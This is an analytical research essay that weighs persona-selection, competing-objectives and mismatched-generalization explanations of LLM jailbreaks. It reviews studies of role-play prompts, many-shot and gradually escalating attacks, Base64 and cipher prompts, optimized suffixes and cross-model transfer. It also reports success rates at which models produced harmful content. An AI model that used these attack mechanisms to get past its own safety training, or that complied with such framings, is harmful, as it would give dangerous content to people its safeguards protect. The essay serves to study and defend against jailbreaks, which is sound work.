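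If jailbreaks work by bringing out a bad character, one might also expect models that describe themselves in darker terms to be easier to jailbreak. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless tasks with six different training objectives. They measured how much the models agreed with statements expressing the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) and how well five jailbreaks worked on them, two of which used role-play.

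Under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, agreement with the dark statements and jailbreak success both rose as training went on. With inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour, agreement rose but jailbreak success stayed fairly low. On Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time after the longest training on mathematics. This is mild evidence against a close link between the Assistant's answers about its character and its vulnerability to jailbreaks. It is still compatible with persona selection, because a questionnaire may not capture how the Assistant behaves, and a jailbreak could bring out a character that the questionnaire did not measure.

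### Who the model takes the user to be

A prompt can also describe the person asking. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested whether this affects refusal in Llama 2 13B Chat. Llama refused every request in a standard harmful set, so they used a language model to make the requests less blatant and kept 100 of the rewritten versions for evaluation. Llama responded to 39% of these without further intervention.

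The user personas came in opposing pairs, such as altruistic and selfish or law-abiding and unlawful. As a control, the team included a user who prefers coffee to tea. They introduced each persona in two ways. The first method put about a hundred first-person statements before the request. The second computed the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions about the trait, then added or subtracted it while the model read the request.

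Statements in the prompt mostly made Llama less likely to respond. Most of the antisocial personas reduced its response rate, and among the prosocial ones only "curious" clearly raised it. The statements also tended to make it refuse the few rewritten requests that had turned out harmless. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model treats a user's claim to be virtuous as grounds for suspicion.

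Changing the activations had a stronger effect, mainly on the harmful requests. Subtracting the "selfish" direction raised the response rate from 39% to 52%, an increase of about a third. Telling the model to fulfil requests did almost nothing, and the best activation intervention aimed directly at refusal raised the response rate by only 7.7%.

These rates should be treated with some caution because they count any reply that began to answer or merely showed willingness to, and because human raters agreed only moderately about which replies were harmful (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

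The plain instruction to comply did not work, which is hard to explain under a version of competing objectives in which any order to answer conflicts with safety. It is less of a problem for the version that Wei and colleagues proposed, in which the orders are harmless in themselves, because an instruction to fulfil harmful requests asks directly for the forbidden behaviour.

The effect of user personas is also hard to describe as a change in which persona answers. In the persona-weight formula, a prompt can raise compliance by increasing the weight of a complying persona, or by changing what the same persona does while the weights stay the same, just as a pharmacist might answer a nurse's question but refuse a stranger's. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found some direct support for the second possibility. When they had the model put its internal representations of a request into words, some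 user personas produced more charitable interpretations of dangerous requests. The Assistant could then comply because it had misjudged the request, without any other persona being involved.

This suggests another way to read the results of Chowdhury and colleagues. An assignment in military intelligence gives the model a role, but it also implies that the question has a legitimate purpose. The persona part may therefore have worked by changing how the Assistant judged the request, and the scenario may have done so even more.

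### How far role-play separates the accounts

Role-play jailbreaks don't clearly favour either account. The experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues contradicts the strict predictions of both, because most refusals remain when the prompt contains only orders or only a character. The orders contributed more to harmful answers than the persona did, about 27 points compared with 15. But the persona's 15 points could come from a change of speaker or from a change in how the Assistant judges the request, and only a change of speaker would support persona selection.

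Their design could separate these explanations with two further versions of the prompt. One would keep the scenario and instructions but replace the professional with an equally expert colleague known for refusing to give dangerous details. The scenario and instructions got harmful answers 65.8% of the time without a persona and 80.2% with the original one. If the new persona brought the rate well below 65.8%, the character's traits would matter, as persona selection predicts. If the rate stayed near 80.2%, any professional role would be enough.

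The other version would give the professional role to the user and leave the model as the Assistant. If that worked as well as giving the role to the model, the simplest explanation would be that the role makes the request look legitimate, and we would not need to suppose that another character had answered.

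## Long lists of examples and gradual escalation

Long lists of examples and gradually escalating conversations work in steps, unlike role-play prompts, which present a character all at once. Researchers can therefore measure how compliance changes with each step. The persona-selection account predicts a particular curve for this change, because each example in which an AI answers a harmful question should shift some persona weight towards a character who complies.

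### The predicted curve

Suppose the examples are independent, and each is r times as likely to appear where a complying persona speaks next as where the Assistant does. Together, n examples are then rⁿ times as likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so

log(odds after n examples) = log(prior odds) + n × log r

The log-odds rise in a straight line, and the probability follows an S-shaped curve. With a prior weight of 0.001 and r = 1.1, the figures are:

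| Examples | Weight of complying persona |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 32 | 2% |
| 64 | 31% |
| 128 | 99.5% |

The weight passes 50% at the 73rd example. If safety training made the prior a thousand times smaller, that point would move only to the 145th.

The account doesn't predict r, which measures how much each example counts, so it predicts the shape of the curve but not its position. In the earlier worked example, a compliant opening was 99 times as likely from the complying persona. If every example counted for that much, five would outweigh a prior of one in a billion. Real attacks need far more examples, perhaps because the examples repeat one another or because the model detects that the user wrote them.

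### What many-shot experiments found

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, gave models up to hundreds of examples before the target question. On Claude 2.0, five examples failed, while 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insults to violent and deceitful content. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. All of these models date from 2023. A refusal classifier judged the responses to harmful requests, so the success rates are weak evidence of the quality of the answers.

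The researchers also measured the log-probability of harmful replies, which fitted a power law:

−average log P(harmful reply | n examples) = C n^(−α) + K

When K is zero, every doubling of the number of examples cuts the left-hand side by the same fraction. If the examples were equal, independent evidence, later doublings would cut it by much more than earlier ones. In the table above, if the complying persona always answers, going from 5 to 10 examples reduces it by about 7%, and going from 128 to 256 reduces it by a factor of about 200,000. The measured curves are much less steep at large numbers of examples, so later examples seem to add less than earlier ones.

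Some of the gap may come from the measurement. On the insult task, the negative log-probability was above 100, and most of that must reflect the exact wording of the reply rather than the decision to give it. Examples that only teach the model a style would also lower this number. But the power law also appeared on the personality questions, which have one-word answers. Averaging could also flatten the curve, because the average of many steep curves with different rates falls more slowly than a typical one.

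Supervised safety training and reinforcement learning both raised the starting point of these curves, C, by making harmful replies less likely when the prompt contained no examples. Neither reduced the slope, α, which is the rate at which further examples helped. An attacker therefore needs a longer prompt, possibly a much longer one. If α were 0.5 and K zero, doubling C would quadruple the number of examples needed.

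This fits the persona-selection account, in which training makes the complying persona less likely at the start but leaves the evidence for it as strong as before. Another experiment fits less well. Anil and colleagues trained models to reply harmlessly to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples, then tested them with more examples. Again, only the starting point changed. This training should have taught the model that the Assistant often refuses after such lists, which would make the lists weaker evidence for the complying persona and reduce the slope.

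The result is also evidence against a simple mismatched-generalization explanation. Adding past-tense requests to fine-tuning data nearly eliminated the past-tense attack, but adding many-shot prompts did not stop the many-shot attack from becoming more effective with more examples.

Two defences that change only the prompt had very different effects. With 205 examples and a request involving deception, putting demonstrations of refusal first reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, while placing written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. If the model were only weighing examples of compliance against examples of refusal, that would explain the small effect of the demonstrations, but not why a short warning outweighed 205 examples. The model seems to have treated the warning as an instruction, which fits the competing-objectives account better.

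Combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks gave mixed results. Adding a compliant opening to each example made harmful replies more likely at every prompt length, as one would expect if separate pieces of evidence multiply the odds. An optimized string had a large effect on prompts without examples but a much smaller one on long prompts. Anil and colleagues suspect that the string works only at certain positions.

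### Fitting Bayesian models to the curves

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, kept the assumption that log-odds rise linearly and tested how well it fits. Their formula can be written as

P(next example | n) = w P⁺ + (1 − w) P⁻

w / (1 − w) = (ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) × (P⁺ / P⁻)^(Kn)

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior weights of the behaviour shown in the examples and of its alternative, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of an example under each, and w is the weight of the shown behaviour after n examples. The constant K (unrelated to the K in the power law) lets an example count for more or less than one full update.

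The team compared this formula with three others, first on small models trained on artificial text and then on seven Gemma and Llama chat models. The errors below are fractions of the average observed probability. For the middle column, the team fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points and used it to predict the rest.

| Formula | Artificial text, all points | Artificial text, predicted points | Seven chat models |
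|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian formula was best at predicting results on long prompts from results on short ones, but only on artificial text. On real models, most differences between the formulas weren't statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues don't claim that language models are Bayesian learners.

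They also compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviour, but the weight on that behaviour still approached 100% after enough examples. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding about slopes. The division between prior and evidence was less clean in the artificial-text models, where heavier fine-tuning also changed the probabilities the models assigned to examples of each behaviour. All four formulas fitted less well as training on preferred and rejected outputs continued.

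Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, instead let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples:

log-odds = b + a m + γ N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b sets the starting log-odds, and m is the strength of steering, which adds a direction associated with the trait to the model's activations. The researchers fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B's answers about whether it would say things typical of personas such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The correlation was the same for Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few examples to match the persona.

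Steering shifted the curve, so a stronger push towards the trait reduced the number of examples needed. The formula predicted the point at which the trait took over with a correlation of 0.97. Very strong steering broke this pattern, and the model's answers fell to chance. The test also didn't check predictions for prompts longer than those used to fit the formula, because the fit included every prompt length at other steering strengths.

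These are good fits, but the exponent 1 − α doesn't come from Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues introduced it because earlier work had found power laws. Redundancy among the examples may explain the slower growth. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) includes a term for overlap between similar harmful examples, so the tenth variation on one theme adds less than the first example of a new theme. The paper also treats harmless examples as evidence for safe behaviour.

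Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested Bayesian updating more directly in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Like the persona weights in the earlier example, a Bayesian learner's predictions about independent examples shouldn't drift on average as it reads its own output. The paper found that language models violate this condition, and that their uncertainty doesn't change with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. The persona-weight formula can therefore be at most an approximation to how models respond to long prompts.

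### Continuing a pattern without a character

A simpler explanation is that the model continues a pattern. After a hundred answered questions, it answers the next one too, and it need not be playing a character to do so. The two explanations are easy to confuse. For example, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), which replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, describes both examples of the "assistant" persona misbehaving and a model that continues the pattern.

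The main evidence for the simpler explanation is that the same curves appear in tasks with no character to infer. Anil and colleagues found power laws on logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B financial sentences with shuffled sentiment labels, so the model had to learn from the examples what each label meant. Their formula predicted the model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. So a good fit to a many-shot curve is not evidence for personas in particular.

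The pattern can't be very superficial, though. In the personality tests, half of the statements called for "yes" and half for "no", so repeating the most common answer would have failed. The model had to infer what the answers had in common, which could have been a character or just a rule for labelling statements.

Anil and colleagues ran a better test by changing the topic of the examples. When the target request involved deception, examples only about discrimination failed, while examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples on the target topic. Persona selection can explain the second result, since someone who answers many kinds of harmful question will probably answer another. A general pattern of answering whatever comes next can also explain it.

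The failure of the narrow examples slightly favours the pattern explanation. The reasoning that Marks and colleagues apply to narrow fine-tuning implies that an Assistant that had repeatedly written discriminatory text should have become more willing to help with deception. A supporter of persona selection could reply that the examples described a bigot, not a liar, but that makes it harder to predict how far any set of examples will generalize.

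A third explanation, from *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), is that the vulnerability comes from limits in how models process long contexts. Length may contribute, but it can't be sufficient on its own, since long lists of narrow examples failed.

In another control, Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The slope hardly changed, and the attack seemed to become somewhat more effective, possibly because safety training hadn't covered these formats. The model's internal representations of the new labels gradually came to resemble those of the usual ones. However, the speaker who answered in the examples apparently also answered the final question, so the examples were still evidence about that speaker.

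A cleaner version would have a named stranger answer all the example questions and leave only the last one to the Assistant. The examples should then lose much of their effect if they work by changing the model's estimate of the Assistant's character, but not if they work by setting up a pattern of questions and answers. A second control would show the Assistant being cruel or dishonest in many exchanges without ever answering a harmful request. Persona selection predicts that this would also make the Assistant comply more often. None of these studies ran either control.

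There is some evidence that examples affect more than a surface pattern. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and co-authors in which examples of a trait in the prompt strengthened an internal direction that also controls that trait. This shows that examples can change something like a character, but not that many-shot jailbreaks depend on such a change.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still calls the mechanism unexplained. It proposes that examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour much as fine-tuning on them would, and offers a defence that adds one fixed safety demonstration. The comparison with fine-tuning doesn't rule out persona selection, because fine-tuning may also work by changing the Assistant's character.

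### Gradual escalation

In gradual escalation, the model writes the earlier replies itself. Each reply makes a slightly more sensitive reply look consistent with the conversation, until a request the model would have refused at the start goes only slightly beyond what it has already written.

Persona selection explains gradual escalation less easily than it seems to. Suppose the complying persona has a prior weight of 0.001 and answers 99% of the questions in a conversation, while the Assistant answers half. Ten answers in a row would raise the complying persona's weight to 0.48, but the model would give ten in a row only about 0.2% of the time. If the questions are mild enough for the Assistant to answer 95% of them, the model answers all ten about 60% of the time, but the complying persona's weight rises only to 0.0015, because the Assistant would probably have given those answers too.

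Escalation must depend on some other factor to work reliably. The model may treat the user's messages as evidence of what kind of conversation this is, or the attacker may go back and try again after each refusal. Models may also overreact to their own earlier replies, a possibility that the results of Falck and colleagues do not rule out. Or the Assistant persona may stay the same but judge the final request more leniently because of the earlier conversation.

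*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) gives some support to the last possibility. It studied an escalation attack called Crescendo and found that, by the end of the conversation, the model's internal representations of the harmful reply were closer to those of harmless text than harmful text. The paper suggests that no single turn looks harmful enough to trigger a refusal. The attack's success therefore looks more like a failure to recognize harm than a switch to a malicious persona.

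Escalating conversations seem to work because of the escalation, not their length alone. *SoK* (2026) compared direct requests, escalating conversations, and conversations of similar length that didn't build towards the harmful goal. On all four models, the conversations without escalation succeeded about as often as direct requests, and the escalating conversations succeeded more often.

Long conversations can even weaken a character. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models told to play a character gradually moved back towards their usual style and safety behaviour. The paper suggests that accumulating dialogue dilutes the original description, whereas in the simple Bayesian sum the description should keep its full value unless later text counts against it. But Marks and colleagues cite evidence that emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant, so the direction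 of drift apparently depends on what the conversation contains.

Wei and colleagues left attacks over several turns as an open question in 2023, and their account mostly explains these attacks after the fact. Competing objectives can explain escalation if a refusal is an unlikely continuation after a run of helpful answers. But the conversations without escalation presumably contained such runs too, and those runs didn't help the attacks. The explanation therefore works only if the earlier answers lead towards the harmful one, and it gives no way to determine how closely they must do so.

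Mismatched generalization comes closer to making a prediction. If safety training consists mostly of single requests, long conversations are an obvious place to look for failures. Consistent with this, Crescendo got past circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal representations associated with harmful output. According to the representation study, protection against single-turn attacks hadn't transferred to multi-turn ones. Confirming the explanation would require knowing how many long conversations the safety training included.

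In 2023, before Anil and colleagues published their curves for long lists of examples, the theorem by Wolf and colleagues predicted that longer prompts would make unwanted behaviour more likely. But nobody had measured the quantities in its length formula for a persona that answers harmful requests, so the theorem couldn't show whether an attacker would need five examples or five hundred.

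## Encoded text and optimized strings as tests of the persona-selection account

Role-play prompts and long lists of examples contain text from which a model could infer who is speaking. A request in Base64, or one followed by a string of meaningless characters, doesn't describe a speaker. If such text is equally likely to precede a reply from any persona, it doesn't change the persona weights, and the model should keep refusing.

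GPT-4 answered about a third of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues sent in Base64. In the earlier worked example, reaching that rate took a prompt 500 times as likely under the complying persona as under the refusing one. Base64 is probably some evidence about the speaker, since it turns up more often in hacking puzzles than in customer service, but a factor of 500 is hard to believe. That factor depends on a starting weight chosen only for illustration, so it gives just a rough idea of how much the persona-selection account has to explain.

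### The "fault in the model" reply

Marks and colleagues accept that optimized strings seem to conflict with persona selection. They think such a string exploits a fault in the network that corrupts its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting a novelist drunk would change what the characters say. They doubt that the string leads the model to expect a more compliant Assistant. They add that search programs select these strings for making the reply open with agreement, and the rest of the reply then follows in character.

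The reply divides the attack into two steps: the model writes an agreeable opening, then goes on to answer. The fault explains the first step, and it has nothing to do with characters. This is the harder step, because safety training had made such an opening very unlikely. In the prefilling experiments by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers only when the experimenters supplied the opening. Persona selection explains only the second step, which ordinary text prediction explains equally well.

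Defending persona selection from refutation with this reply requires conceding the decisive step, so persona selection can't be a complete theory of jailbreaks. Marks and colleagues can reasonably concede this, since they never claimed that personas explain everything a model does.

The training-failure account does no better at explaining why these few strings work. Safety training didn't cover them, but it didn't cover most other meaningless strings either, and almost none of those stop a model from refusing.

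The reply does make a testable claim, which is that the string matters only because of the opening it produces. Researchers could write the opening themselves and vary the string:

| Opening supplied | String | If the string acts only through the opening | If the string also weakens refusal later on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Absent | Often complies | Often complies |
| Agreement | Present | Complies equally often | Complies more often |
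| Refusal | Present | Keeps refusing | Sometimes switches to an answer |

If a string exploits a fault in the model, changing a few of its characters should also usually stop it from working. A description of an outlaw chemist still works when reworded, because the new words describe the same man.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that optimized strings often work on requests and models for which nobody optimized them. It identifies three statistical properties of the models' activations that correlate with this transfer. If Marks and colleagues are right that the strings exploit a fault, many models must share it, though one might expect a fault to be specific to one network.

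This hard case may be getting rarer in practice. Angell (2026), in a talk on why jailbreaks transfer, said that most current models recognize such strings and refuse. The theoretical difficulty remains, because the older models that failed also had an Assistant persona.

### Whether the Assistant is weaker in code

A supporter of persona selection has a better explanation for why encoded input works. Post-training selects the Assistant using conversations that are mostly in plain text and common languages. It includes few examples of the Assistant in Base64 or Zulu, so it may specify the Assistant's behavior there less precisely. The persona weights would then be closer to those of the pretrained model, which gives more weight to speakers who answer whatever people ask. Under this explanation, an encoded prompt can work without describing a villain.

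This sounds much like mismatched generalization, and both explanations predict that the model will refuse less often where training data is thin. They differ about the Assistant's other traits, such as its tone, honesty and the way it describes itself. If the Assistant is poorly specified in Base64, those traits should weaken too. If only the habit of refusing fails to carry over, the model could answer the harmful request while otherwise remaining recognizably the Assistant.

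Researchers could test the persona explanation with harmless questions. They would ask a model, in many languages and codes, who it is and how it would handle ordinary dilemmas, then score how closely its answers match the ones it gives in English. They would first have to confirm that the model understands each language or code well, since a confused answer would look like a change of character. If the explanation is right, refusals should fail in the same languages and codes where the Assistant's other traits weaken, even after controlling for the amount of safety data in each.

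A training experiment would be more decisive. Developers could fine-tune a model on ordinary, helpful conversations written in a code, none containing refusals, and mix in plain-English refusals so that the fine-tuning doesn't erode safety in general. Persona selection predicts that the model would start refusing in the code too, because it would have learned that the Assistant is speaking there. On a strict reading of mismatched generalization, the rate of refusals in the code should hardly change.

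The existing evidence weighs somewhat against the persona explanation. An encoded request usually arrives in the normal chat format, and the markers that introduce the Assistant's turn are strong evidence that the Assistant speaks next. Results from Aziz and colleagues also suggest that in many low-resource languages the model registers harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. That would explain the failure even if the Assistant persona remained active.

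### A cipher experiment without a cipher

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested whether safety training in natural language carries over to ciphers. Supporters of either account could cite the experiment in support of their view. The system prompt told the model to act as a cipher expert and communicate in the cipher, explained how the cipher works, and included three enciphered examples of unsafe answers. They then enciphered each request and used a program to decipher the reply.

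They also tried a version called SelfCipher, which used no cipher. The prompt still told the model that it was an expert in an unspecified code and should communicate in it, but the examples, the request and the reply were all in ordinary language.

The table gives their results for English requests about crime. Human annotators judged whether replies were valid, meaning natural and relevant, in samples of 50. GPT-4 judged whether replies were unsafe, and the unsafe rate is the share of all replies to the 199 requests. A human check found that GPT-4's judgements on this topic were 96.3% accurate on average.

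| Prompt | GPT-3.5 valid | GPT-3.5 unsafe | GPT-4 valid | GPT-4 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain request with three unsafe examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Morse code | 0% | not reported | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar cipher | 0% | not reported | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII codes | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| SelfCipher | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

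Yuan and colleagues present their study as confirming and extending mismatched generalization, and some of their results fit that description. GPT-3.5 couldn't hold a conversation in Morse code or the Caesar cipher, so those attacks couldn't work on it. Invented ciphers that don't occur in pretraining data didn't work either.

The title "GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe" overstates the role of intelligence. With ASCII codes, GPT-3.5 gave fewer unsafe replies than GPT-4, but also only half as many valid ones. Assuming that every unsafe reply was valid, about 78% of GPT-3.5's valid replies were unsafe, compared with 68% of GPT-4's. These are rough estimates because the validity figures come from 50 replies each. They suggest that GPT-4 was more vulnerable to ASCII mainly because it was better at reading and writing the codes.

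The SelfCipher result is harder for mismatched generalization to explain. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 73.4% of the time with the Caesar cipher and 70.9% of the time with SelfCipher, which uses the same kind of prompt without a cipher. Most of the cipher's apparent effect could therefore come from the role, the instructions and the examples. The similar rates don't prove that the two prompts work for the same reason, but they mean the Caesar result isn't clean evidence that safety training missed the encoding. The Base64 test by Wei and colleagues is better evidence because it sent the encoded request without a role or examples.

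Yuan and colleagues suggest that the prompt activates a "secret cipher" that language models already have. SelfCipher would then still be a case of mismatched generalization, because the model would be treating ordinary words as code. But the replies were in ordinary language, and the success rate alone is not evidence that the model enciphered anything.

Persona selection seems better able to explain SelfCipher, because the prompt consists of a role and three examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. With the examples alone, GPT-4 gave only two unsafe replies out of 199. Adding the cipher framing multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 240, although the true factor could be quite different because the first count is so small. On the persona-weight formula, the framing would have to be very strong evidence for a complying speaker, but an expert in codes isn't obviously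 immoral. People who agree to talk in code may tend to have something to hide, but nobody had made that prediction before seeing the result.

Competing objectives could also explain these results. Yuan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's higher rates to its better grasp of instructions. SelfCipher fits this explanation well, because GPT-4 gave unsafe replies nearly twice as often as GPT-3.5 even though there was nothing to decode. A model that follows instructions more closely would be more likely to adopt the framing and copy the pattern of the examples. However, the instruction doesn't rule out a refusal, since the model could in principle refuse in code.

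Changing the role would help distinguish these readings. If a prompt about an expert in bridge design, with matching instructions and the same three examples, produced unsafe replies about as often as the cipher-expert prompt, any unusual system prompt might have the same effect. If the rate fell to a few percent, something about codes must matter. Another version could give the speakers an innocent reason for using code, such as a puzzle club. Persona selection predicts that this would restore many of the refusals, while the "secret cipher" hypothesis predicts that it wouldn't.

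### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Researchers could distinguish between the accounts by checking which jailbreaks transfer from one model to another. Different models learn about heroes, villains and helpful experts from similar text, so prompts that work by describing a character should transfer widely. A string that exploits a fault in one model should transfer only to models with the same fault.

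In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies per prompt from each model. They scored the replies with the StrongREJECT grader, so replies that complied without giving useful content scored low. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score over the ten replies, and its success as the highest of the ten scores.

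To measure how similar two models are, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's activations at the end of every prompt, four fifths of the way through the network, and found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. This gives each model a set G of neighbouring pairs, and the similarity of models A and B is

similarity(A, B) = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

The score is 1 if the models' lists of neighbouring prompts match completely and 0 if they never overlap. It uses only these lists, so it can compare networks of different sizes.

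Angell and colleagues then asked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. In the talk, Angell called the overall correlation loose and said similarity might be a proxy for something else.

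*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a reason why dissimilar models can share jailbreaks. It proves in a simple setting that two networks can give the same outputs for the same inputs while representing those inputs differently. An attack on the input can then work on both networks, but an attack on one network's representations fails on the other. The paper also reports attacks on the representations of language models that jailbroke those models but failed to transfer. So when a nonsense string works on two models, we can't conclude that it has a hidden meaning for both, or even that they represent it the same way.

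To test for causation, Angell and colleagues made models more alike by fine-tuning a student model on a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, using three pairs from different families. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals to keep it from losing its safety training. The students never saw how the teachers responded to harmful requests. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and in all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

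For the fixed set of prompts, the teacher didn't change, so its average score could rise only because different prompts now counted as strong against the student. Some may have dropped out because the student had learned to resist them. Angell described one such prompt, the AIM role-play, which worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but not on its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. After the fine-tuning, Qwen began to refuse it. Losing prompts that the teacher resists raises the transfer score even though no jailbreak has become more effective.

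The refusals mixed into the training are a more obvious cause of the AIM result than persona selection. Angell said that without them the harmless examples broke the student's safety training completely. Persona selection could also explain the result, because thousands of replies in the style of Llama's Assistant could have made Qwen's Assistant more like it, including in what it refuses. A control with the same refusals and Qwen's own harmless replies would show whether the teacher contributed anything. Angell also cautioned against drawing large conclusions from AIM, as it was the only jailbreak for which this happened.

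The experiment with optimized strings is stronger evidence, because the team created new strings for each version of the student. Strings optimized against the fine-tuned students transferred to the teachers better than strings optimized against the originals, and most of the gain was in the larger models. The strings describe no character, so this result supports the idea that similar models share a fault. It also slightly complicates the reply by Marks and colleagues. The search aimed at a complete harmful answer, not just an agreeable opening, so these strings may affect more than the first few words.

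Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks do not happen just because safety training fails to generalize, and that models have a deeper flaw in how they represent text. The evidence does not fully support the first claim. Models from one family often share training data, so they probably share gaps in coverage as well as representations. The experiment with students and teachers from different families reduces this concern. But a flawed representation could be why safety training fails to generalize. If an unusual prompt barely activates the mechanism that triggers refusals, researchers can call that either a flaw in the representation or a gap in coverage.

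### Persona prompts compared with ciphers

The later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher-based ones. Its proposed explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, whereas ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

Both persona selection and mismatched generalization would predict this. The 20 models differ enormously in size, and a cipher can work only on those that can read it. Angell noted in the talk that ciphers often obscure a request so much that the model gives a useless answer. If a cipher jailbreaks a 70-billion-parameter model but a 500-million-parameter model can't read it, the difference in reading ability can explain why the jailbreak failed to transfer. A fairer comparison would include only pairs of models that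 decode the cipher equally well on harmless questions. If persona prompts still transferred much better than ciphers, reading ability couldn't be the reason.

The label "persona-style" may also be too broad. Angell's examples in the talk included automated rewriting methods such as PAIR, whose prompts appeal to authority or claim an educational purpose and often give the model no character to play. These prompts may transfer well because many models treat a request more leniently when it seems justified, as the role-play experiments also suggested.

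There is some evidence that jailbreaks that look very different work in a similar way. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction from a model's activations on one class of jailbreak and used it to make jailbreaks of quite different classes less effective. If character-based prompts and other jailbreaks do share a mechanism, a change of character is unlikely to fully explain it.

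### Refusal when the Assistant isn't speaking

Persona selection treats refusal as a trait of the Assistant, so a model should refuse much less when writing text that isn't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues find that, for most text, a post-trained model outside the chat format behaves much like one that has only been pretrained. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook's metadata instead of writing a poem.

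Extremely harmful text is an exception. Marks and colleagues say that trained models in general strongly resist writing certain kinds of it outside the Assistant's turn, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the document on a biological weapon. They also point to the coin-flip experiment, in which the model favoured the outcome that led to the more agreeable task. They take both results as evidence that a trained model is no longer purely a text predictor.

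They offer three interpretations. The Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. The network itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's. Or it may have learned to predict stories in which events tend to go the way the Assistant would like. They don't think the observations give much reason to prefer one interpretation over the others.

The same post also allows for a simpler possibility, that post-training adds something like a content filter that all of the model's text has to pass through. The post doesn't apply this idea to the biological-weapon example, but a filter would easily explain that example and both of the hard cases for persona selection. An encoded request could get through because the filter doesn't recognize it, and an optimized string could get through by disrupting the filter. The model wouldn't need to change its view of who is speaking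 in either case.

The coin-flip experiment counts against a narrow filter of this kind. Neither "heads" nor "tails" is harmful, so a filter that checked only the words being written would not favour either. The preference appeared across 50 versions, which combined five tasks the model likes with five it dislikes and swapped the sides of the coin. In the published example, though, the disliked task was also dangerous, so the model may have been avoiding harm rather than choosing the task it liked more. Pairing a task the Assistant enjoys with one that is merely tedious would distinguish these explanations. If the model still favoured the enjoyable task, more of the Assistant's character than its refusals must influence text outside its own turn.

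## What internal measurements show during a jailbreak

The transcript of a successful jailbreak often fits all three explanations, but the model's activations may not. Each explanation makes predictions about how strongly the model represents the request as harmful, how strongly it tends towards refusing, and how close its current persona is to the Assistant.

### A different sign for each explanation

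| Explanation | Harm | Refusal | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | Hardly registered | Never triggered | The Assistant |
| Competing objectives | Registered | Outweighed | The Assistant |
| Persona selection | Registered | Weak | Far from the Assistant |

The sign for mismatched generalization assumes that safety training depends on the model recognizing harm. If the link from recognition to refusal also holds only for familiar inputs, a model could recognize harm in an unfamiliar input and still not refuse. Aziz and colleagues' results on rare languages suggest that recognition is a matter of degree, since their models often registered harm too weakly to trigger a refusal.

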